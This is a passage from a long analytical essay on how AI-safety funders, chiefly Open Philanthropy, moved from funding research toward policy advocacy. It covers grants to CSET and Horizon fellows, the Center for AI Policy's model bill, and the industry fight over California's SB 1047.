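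Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organization, made AI risk a priority the next year. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (May 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But Karnofsky thought that regulating the AI of 2016 would probably do more harm than good, by slowing useful systems that posed few risks or by driving research underground or abroad. He worried that people paid to talk about misuse would have reason to seek as much attention as possible, and that alarming coverage, some of which already existed, would turn AI researchers against the subject. He therefore wanted to pay for independent analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts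 ended up arguing against it for the foreseeable future. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had been one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers on AI risk since at least 2015.

### Muehlhauser's account of the grants

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, explained them in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), which opens with a success in nuclear security. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Ash Carter, then at Harvard, and others wrote a report on how Soviet control of the weapons might fail, for a proliferation task force funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and Nunn recalled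 that they built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governance can greatly reduce the risk from a technology. It is a weaker argument for research than it looks because, by Carter's own account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. They also didn't need a study to know that stray warheads were dangerous. Briefing senators and drafting a bill is also advocacy, so the foundations funded research and advocacy together.

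For AI, Muehlhauser did not know what the equivalent bill should contain. A funder cannot directly bring about a good outcome from transformative AI, so it has to choose what he called an intermediate goal, something it can achieve sooner that should improve the odds later. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to solve the safety problems. Muehlhauser doubted whether money could achieve such goals and also whether achieving them would be good, and he called the second doubt sign uncertainty.

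He thought the risk of doing harm mattered more to Open Philanthropy than ordinary failure did. The organization practices what it calls hits-based giving, in which most grants may come to nothing as long as a few succeed enormously. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If the grant instead has a 40 percent chance of producing nothing and a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, or one for every $50,000. A funder that requires a minimum benefit per dollar may turn the second grant down, even though it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

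### When to campaign and when to wait

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the value of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costs $1 million and is certain to get its law passed. The law has a 60 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The campaign's expected value is 60 − 40 = 20 units, compared with 100 if the law were certain to do good. Now suppose the funder first spends another $1 million on research that reveals whether the law would do good or harm. The funder would then campaign only if the law would do good, which raises the expected value to 60 units. The research adds 40 units by avoiding the expected harm, twice the value of the campaign alone.

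Research seldom settles such a question for certain, though. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose the funder campaigns anyway if it doesn't. The expected value is then 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 40*q*. Waiting also has a price, because legislators who would pass a bill this year may have lost interest in three years' time. Setting aside the cost of the research, the chance that the opportunity will last has to be at least 20 ÷ (20 + 40*q*) for waiting to be the better choice:

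| Chance that research settles the sign | Expected value if the opportunity lasts | Chance of lasting needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 33% |
| 50% | 40 | 50% |
| 25% | 30 | 67% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

Muehlhauser had some reason to think that *q* was small. In 2021 he wrote that he and several others had been trying for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing, and that it wasn't clear they understood the question much better than before. The case for doing research first is also stronger when bad laws are hard to undo. If legislators could quickly repair a bad law, so that it did only 50 units of harm, the campaign alone would be worth 40 units and perfect research would add only 20.

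### What the grants bought

Muehlhauser put most of the money into research on how AI might develop and which goals to pursue, into training people for policy careers, and into advice for governments and companies. He was willing to fund advocacy only for the few goals he had come to think were good. His examples were better methods for showing that an advanced AI system will behave as intended, and wider awareness of how hard this is. He had no settled list of such goals because his views were still changing. His examples of goals that might do harm included tighter regulation.

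He listed 37 grants made since 2015 that were aimed at least partly at AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. He estimated that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to governance work. Most of the recipients were universities and think tanks. The others included a career-advice charity, a consultancy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. None was set up to campaign for binding rules on frontier AI. OpenAI, then a nonprofit and later a frontier developer, received $30 million over three years from 2017.

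Open Philanthropy's biggest commitment was to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the founding grant of $55 million over five years, made in January 2019. Two more grants followed in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, bringing the total to about $102 million. The case for the founding grant rested largely on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for a White House post in early 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant that August.

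Open Philanthropy believed that national security officials in Washington cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and it meant its grant to CSET to correct this. It worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature regulation, but trusted the staff to communicate carefully.

By its third anniversary, CSET had published 165 reports and 357 translations of Russian and Chinese documents. Its experts had received a dozen invitations to testify before Congress, which had also asked for their advice on provisions of three defense and intelligence laws. Nineteen former staff and students had moved into public service. CSET also reported that the CHIPS for America Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2021 defense authorization law, incorporated findings from its research on semiconductor supply chains. CSET listed the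 CHIPS and Science Act as a 2022 milestone in that work, along with visa rule changes it had recommended in 2019 and 2020.

These are CSET's own claims, and officials can cite or consult a think tank without changing what they do. But 12 invitations to testify in three years is a lot for a new organization. It is less clear that CSET had the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had hoped for. Its best-known successes, on chip manufacturing and foreign talent, concerned American competitiveness, which policymakers already cared about. Those successes may have earned CSET a hearing on accidents and arms races, or strengthened the habit that the grant was supposed to correct, so it can be uncertain whether research, too, does more good than harm.

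The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, received far less. Open Philanthropy lists $450,000 for it in 2020, which paid for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc, and a later $2.5 million for building the field, apparently from December 2021. GovAI produced research and trained newcomers. One of its best-known early proposals, the Windfall Clause of 2020, would have had AI companies voluntarily commit in advance to sharing any extraordinarily large profits. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran AI seminars for congressional staff, which Muehlhauser counted among the most useful work in the field. He added that each item on his list had probably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly.

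### Was it right to wait?

Open Philanthropy still defends the approach. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (October 2025), Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and present the early grants as a response to uncertainty. They say they deliberately funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies. They don't mention the earlier fear that talking about risk might provoke regulation. Their position on laws has changed. They now write that governments can and should use many policy tools right away, and name California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, among the proposals they find valuable. They remain skeptical of rules that do nothing about the worst risks.

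There were good reasons for the early caution. A law written in 2016 would have had to define dangerous AI a year before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and six years before ChatGPT. Legislators would probably have aimed it at the wrong systems. Such mistakes can last. Congress, for example, did not loosen its limits on state rules for cigarette advertising until 2009. An early campaign might also have made AI safety one party's cause. Berger and Oehlsen think this would be a serious mistake, because American lawmaking usually needs votes from both parties. CSET reported that both the Trump and Biden administrations had taken up its work on immigration. A group known for lobbying against one side would have had more trouble getting both to use its work. Karnofsky also had reason to worry about the field's credibility in 2016, when most of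 the AI researchers his staff consulted hadn't spent much time thinking about these risks.

But none of this explains how research would become law. Carter needed a foundation president to get him a meeting with two senators. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny at CSET, made a similar point about semiconductors. Experts had known about weaknesses in the chip supply chain for decades, he said, but action came only once people connected them to national and economic security. In a quote on CSET's website, he credited its analysts with "actionable reports and the willingness to do the work to implement them". The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation launched its state coalitions a year after its first tobacco research grants. Its position was easier, since by 1992 hardly anyone outside the industry doubted that less smoking would be good.

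Muehlhauser also treats tighter regulation as a single goal, though some rules are much more likely to do harm than others. A transparency law would do little damage if it turned out to be unnecessary, and the developers' reports would help settle whether stricter rules were a good idea. A funder could have sought such a law without first settling that question. In 2018 developers would have had much less to report, but an agency set up then would have had some years to learn its job.

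The delay looks risky given Karnofsky's own forecast of at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. Tobacco campaigners got their federal law 18 years after the foundation's first grants. At that pace, a campaign begun in 2015 would win its law in 2033, and one begun in 2023, when Open Philanthropy started to fund AI advocacy groups, would win in 2041. An AI campaign could go faster, since one alarming incident might achieve as much as years of organizing, but campaigners would need a bill and allies ready when it happens.

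Berger and Oehlsen write that AI's economic importance has produced "a new and well-financed opposition to many AI safety efforts". Advocates in 2018 would have faced far fewer lobbyists, but they would have been asking legislators to regulate a danger that few AI researchers had examined closely, and most of the evidence did not exist yet.

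## 2023: the first AI advocacy groups and the first attacks on their funders

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later the heads of the largest developers were asking Congress to regulate them. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. None of them had signed an open letter that March asking for a six-month pause in training. In July Amodei asked the same subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime for new models.

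The developers disagreed about what the law should contain. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". An executive who calls for rules at a hearing also gives up very little, since he can still fight the details once there is a bill. In early 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star Spangled AI* reported that frontier developers had spent the previous year backing away from their support for regulation.

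Open Philanthropy's grantmaker had changed his mind a month before Altman's hearing. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed measures that he now thought would reduce the risk on balance. Training a frontier model or assembling a very large cluster of advanced chips would require a license. Developers would undergo tests by an independent auditor, report incidents and face clearer liability for harm, and the government would have ways to shut down large training runs quickly. Muehlhauser said the United States generally over-regulates, but he thought ambitious rules were justified because half of the experts who responded to a survey saw a reasonable chance that AI would turn out extremely badly.

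He wrote that these were his own views and that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares. He was still unsure which policies would do good, and wrote that further analysis might show any of the measures to be harmful. In a footnote he guessed that a national research cloud, which would give academics cheap computing power, would do harm by increasing the number of people able to train dangerous models. Some of the new AI policy groups in Washington soon supported such a cloud.

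Muehlhauser also said that, to his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail to implement immediately. Green-Lowe later concluded that Congress had been ready to act in the spring of 2023, after the warnings from Altman and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that the AI safety movement wasted the chance because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network to push one. His account is some evidence, though not very strong, that funding research first lost the movement a chance at legislation. He also calls that Congress historically slow and unproductive, so it might well have ignored a finished bill.

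### A model law and its lobbyists

Four volunteers without political experience started the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. Its launch post that August, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, said the group wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI". A new federal authority would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware used to train them and shut down development in a clear emergency. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harms, even if they had not been careless. The group's first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a program backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The group told policymakers openly that it feared human extinction from AI, which many others in the field avoided doing.

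The following April, the Center for AI Policy (2024) turned this into a full bill. It proposed a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration that would issue permits, with civil and criminal penalties for developers that broke the rules. Neil Chilson attacked the bill's emergency powers in Reason magazine. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

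A second version, from the Center for AI Policy (2025), relied on private auditors and gave a government agency a smaller role, which Green-Lowe hoped would appeal more to Republicans. A developer would have to hire an auditor, and a small federal office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage could sue. The group did not ask for a pause in AI development, because when its lobbyists raised the idea, congressional staff gave them blank stares and ended the meeting.

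Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or roughly 50 a quarter. Congress has 535 members, so the group can have met with only a small part of it regularly. He also said three offices had accepted the group's edits to their bills. None of those bills passed, and he followed Washington etiquette by not naming the offices, so outsiders cannot check what the edits did. The group closed in 2025 for lack of money.

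Several organizations began work in Washington at about the same time, and they differed a good deal in what they wanted:

| Group | Legal form | Early money | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | 501(c)(4) | Lightspeed Grants and private donors | Licenses, later audits; liability; emergency powers |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Open Philanthropy had given its sister charity $5.2 million | Federal action on catastrophic risk |
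| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | A co-founder's own money | Funds for federal AI standards and public computing |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy | None: it trains and pays policy staff |

Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation who runs a telehealth company, told Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, that he was the group's only funder. Matsakis also described the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which published opinion polls and started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Its head, Daniel Colson, had once been active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety donors. By 2023 he was distancing himself from it. One of the movement's biggest donors, the cryptocurrency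 billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, had been arrested for fraud in December 2022.

Encode is older than these groups. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, while in high school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. It organized students, so it had something closer to the membership that Skocpol and Goss thought the climate and gun campaigns lacked. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund later sponsored California's SB 1047.

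The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024). Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, by Green-Lowe's figure. Its quarterly average was about 30 times what the two groups together spent in those three months.

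### Open Philanthropy moves toward advocacy

By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on reducing the risks of future AI, according to Matsakis. It was now funding policy advocacy too, including a grant to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank that began as a network of conservatives in the technology industry. A conservative group could presumably get a hearing in Republican offices that distrusted effective altruists. The grant also fits Open Philanthropy's wish to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan cause.

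Open Philanthropy also has a 501(c)(4) arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which can lobby and support groups that do. The fund still used the old name in 2026. Legis1, which tracks lobbying disclosures, found two reports for the second quarter of that year, each showing $110,000 paid to the Kyle House Group, a Washington lobbying firm. The reports also list the same four lobbyists, so one may be a corrected copy of the other. Neither report lists the issue they lobbied on.

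Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invites research, training programs and policy proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement, and has no category for campaigns to get those proposals adopted. Yet in 2025 Open Philanthropy advertised for someone to lead its "US AI policy engagement and advocacy work" and direct funding to promising efforts. It seems to have preferred to choose advocates itself rather than invite them to apply.

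### Fellows in Congress

Horizon, which did not lobby, attracted the most criticism. Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for the fellowship while recruiting for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He kept meeting engineers who wanted to work in policy but had no experience in it. Open Philanthropy incubated the project in 2022, before he had a nonprofit of his own, and paid almost $3 million for the first group of fellows. Both sides say that Zwetsloot ran it independently.

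Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then look for a host, such as a Senate office, a federal department or a think tank. Host and fellow choose each other, and Horizon pays the salary for a year or two. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot gave the usual salary as $105,000, well below what AI companies pay. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government. The tax limits on lobbying apply to messages sent to lawmakers and do not obviously cover an aide who drafts a bill at a senator's request.

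Bordelon's article, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy's money paid more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at a closed meeting between senators and technology executives.

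The article also described Open Philanthropy's ties to developers, starting with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny, the former CSET director, had just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. He now ran the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

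From these facts the article suggested that the network was steering Congress toward distant dangers and toward licensing, which would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Its evidence that fellows were writing AI bills was thin, and rested mostly on an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's likely tasks. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said his fellow worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's office said his fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. The best-documented case of someone promoting a licensing plan involved Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. He emailed a proposal to a network of policy groups, said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because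 the document was unfinished.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or send them to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from anyone who wanted to influence specific policies. The newspaper's editors added that Horizon's other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

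Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that financial interests motivated the organization or its grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Levine argued that licensing rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and help smaller ones, which would be exempt. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the rules would entrench the few companies that could afford to comply. Both effects are possible, because a start-up that never trains a frontier model would gain from the exemption, while one that hoped to overtake OpenAI would first have to pay for a license. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly rejected licensing, which makes it less likely that the network promoted the policy to serve the developers.

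Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, thinks fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. This objection does not depend on what any fellow did. Levine and Zwetsloot pointed out that other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows. Still, a funder with strong views on AI law paid people to work on AI in the offices writing that law. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where such fellows come from. This seems reasonable, even though Horizon already listed its fellows on its website.

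Within days, Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert, a stronger word than the public list of fellows supports. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen skeptical researchers said that effective altruists' money was skewing the debate in Congress. By 2024, opponents of strict rules had money too. IBM and Meta led their looser campaign, with help from Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Politico extracts in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

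### How donors reacted

The evidence that this coverage frightened donors consists of testimony, mostly from people who were not donors. In 2025 a government relations professional, commenting on Green-Lowe's appeal for funds, wrote that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. The commenter named Politico but did not know whether the coverage had affected any of the Center for AI Policy's funders. Another commenter assumed it had and accused the funders of giving in to pressure.

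A third commenter suggested, also without much confidence, that many large funders might be reluctant to pay for anything that slows AI down because they own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do. Tallinn is a counterexample, since he invested early in Anthropic and still helped pay for the Center for AI Policy. Some of the caution also predates Politico's story. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cited an earlier complaint by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, that effective altruist funders avoided public pause campaigns to protect their influence with AI companies.

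The timing also suggests that the Politico articles did not have a large effect on donations. Green-Lowe says that in 2024, months after the articles, several donors wrote six-figure checks to his group after a single half-hour call. The money dried up in 2025. Funders who turned him down that year told him that they had better options, that politics no longer looked like an effective route to AI safety, or that they had heard poor reports of his group. By his account, none mentioned the press, though a donor worried about publicity might not have said so.

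## 2024: developers and advocates fight over California's SB 1047

Congress did not act on the licensing and auditing proposals it heard in 2023, and the argument moved to California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047. This gave advocates a finished bill and a legislator backing it, which they had lacked in Washington. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organizations that help write it and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action.

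### What the bill required

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any model of similar capability regardless of the computing used. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning that the model could make it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or crimes the model committed by itself.

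A developer that could rule this out had to certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not rule it out had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that set out its tests. It could not train or release the model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Companies running large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

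The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The state could revise the number of operations from 2027 but could adjust the dollar figure only for inflation. Every covered developer now had the same duties, even if it thought its models harmless. These duties included the shutdown capability, a published safety protocol, a yearly outside audit, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", and the bill still banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

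Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who writes the newsletter thezvi, summed up the safeguards as mostly requiring developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Much of the bill was a transparency law of this kind, but the audits, the duty of care and the release ban went further, because a developer could publish an honest plan and still break the law.

The bill would not have applied to anyone when it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to be covered.

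The attorney general could seek only modest fines, up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model just over the threshold, that meant $10 million and then $30 million, compared with the $500 million of damage that counted as a critical harm. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

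### What changed, and for whom

Wiener amended the bill several times. The largest changes came in mid-August, as it left the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, listed these changes and the reasons for them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | February | August | Who wanted it, or why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | For any violation | Only after harm or with an imminent threat to public safety | Anthropic, among others |
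| False certificates | Perjury | No new crime | Critics who feared misuse of criminal penalties |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Anthropic, and others who feared excessive overhead |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against harm | Reasonable care | Nobody can foresee every harm |
| Prices | One public price list for all customers | Dropped | Startups and larger companies |
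| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release | Developers may not know in advance which tests they need |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 | An Assembly committee had proposed them from 2028 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the state | Redacted copy to the public | The Frontier Model Division no longer existed to receive it |

Most of these changes helped developers, but the last two made the bill stricter. The Assembly privacy committee also made it stricter in June by removing the exemption for developers that certified their models as safe.

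The change to the fines mattered most to Anthropic. After the change, an imminent threat was enough for a fine, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could now sue only after a catastrophe. The February text had required the attorney general to sue whenever there was reasonable cause to suspect a violation, while the final text let the attorney general decide.

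### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's first letter, which the Los Angeles Times (2024) dated to 23 July, offered support if Wiener changed the bill. The company wanted California to hold developers responsible for the catastrophes they caused instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Anthropic thought this would give each developer a reason to write a good safety protocol while experts were still working out what a good one contained.

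On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) still objected to court orders issued before any harm occurred, identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. It also had doubts about the state's new power to bind auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

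Anthropic had a commercial reason to favor what was left of the bill. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider whether its protocol was better or worse than those of comparable developers. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, before most of its rivals, and could expect to do well in that comparison. Like the hypothetical firm A, it supported a rule close to its own practice. It may also have believed that the bill would make AI safer, and we can't tell from the letters which reason mattered more.

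OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day, telling Wiener that it supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but that only the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies have the expertise to judge weapons risks and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

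Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill and had acknowledged that its core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". The first claim is nearly true. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, but only to say that a state should not handle such matters. He did not discuss the thresholds, the audits, the shutdown capability or the penalties, and he did not link the predicted departure of engineers to any particular duty. The letter does not support Wiener's second claim. Kwon endorsed the intent behind some provisions but never called any of them reasonable or implementable.

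Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download and modify, so it cannot control what people later do with them.

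The Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, had found the same weakness in June. The draft held the original developer responsible for a modified copy until somebody had added 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, nearly a third of the original threshold. Much less training could alter a model. OpenAI's customers could start to change a model's behavior with about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), whereas GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against as much retraining as the draft allowed. The August amendments eased the problem by requiring only reasonable care and holding developers responsible only for harms they had caused or materially enabled.

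Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, ThePrint reported. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers, Local News Matters (2024) found. Anthropic, the developer friendliest to the bill, was more critical of those protections.

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, argued that the bill would reach startups because its threshold was arbitrary and could shift. It also objected to the criminal penalties and the shutdown requirement, and said the bill favored closed models over open ones. The objection to criminal penalties was fair until Wiener removed the perjury clause. The argument about startups was weaker, because a company that spends more than $100 million on computing for one model is hardly small, and the state could not lower that figure. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's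 control, not copies that other people had downloaded.

Business associations mostly asked for delay. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, wanted the legislature to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished its safety standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work, and asked Newsom for a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms theoretical. It cited research on models like ChatGPT, which is of little use in judging a bill that covered only models about ten times larger than any that existed.

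Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. OpenAI and the Chamber both cited Lofgren in their letters.

### The bill's supporters inside the industry

Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training frontier models, posted on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill, though he called it a tough decision. In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Newsom to sign it, arguing that testing the most powerful models for severe harms was feasible and appropriate. They were a small share of those companies' staff, but some of them presumably knew the tests well, so their letter is some evidence that engineers could do what the bill required.

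*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it had no licensing regime. The bill was much milder than the Center for AI Policy's model law, and milder than what Altman had asked the Senate for in May 2023.

### Did they oppose this bill or any bill?

The August amendments are a rough test of what opponents disliked most about the bill. Wiener removed the perjury clause, the new agency and fines for harmless violations. If these had been the main objections, some opponents should have changed sides. Anthropic did, but OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce sent letters opposing the bill within a week of the amendments. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but wrote that substantial problems remained in how the bill worked. For most opponents, then, the provisions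 Wiener removed were not the main problem.

The bill's remaining provisions could still worry a company's lawyers. Its defenders and the Assembly privacy committee argued that developers already claimed to do most of what it required. But putting those promises in a statute would have exposed developers to enforcement by the attorney general, outside audits and unlimited damages. The earlier Firm A example counted only the cost of complying, which gave most developers little reason to fight SB 1047. Adding the risk of being sued explains much more of their behavior.

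OpenAI's proposed alternatives to the bill are better evidence that it opposed binding rules in general. Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported. One would give the new US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. None would have put a safety duty on developers. He did not mention licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had proposed 15 months earlier. If the company had wanted strong federal rules and feared only a patchwork of state laws, it could have named the duties it would accept from Congress.

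The trade associations' arguments for waiting for federal standards, for Congress or for a real catastrophe would also have ruled out any state bill that year, however well written. Meta's position is harder to judge because its complaint about open models was partly right. A law without liability for modified copies might have cost Meta much less, but Meta did not commit in its letter to supporting one.

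In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google resisted SB 1047, which would have created enforceable state rules, even after its author had weakened it. This does not show that they would resist every binding rule, since no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Anthropic's example shows that a developer could accept such a law after helping to rewrite it. But the comparative-advantage argument depends less on what developers would accept than on what they would fund. No developer sponsored the bill, and Anthropic's public contribution was a letter of qualified support a week before the Assembly voted.

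### Who paid for the campaign

The bill's three sponsors ran the campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the clearest link to AI safety money, because Open Philanthropy had funded its sister charity. The other two came from outside the community concerned mainly with human extinction. Encode had begun with a campaign about algorithms in bail decisions, and Economic Security California Action works mostly on economic policy. The bill therefore had a wider base than the Washington groups did, though the voters who would benefit from it were no better organized.

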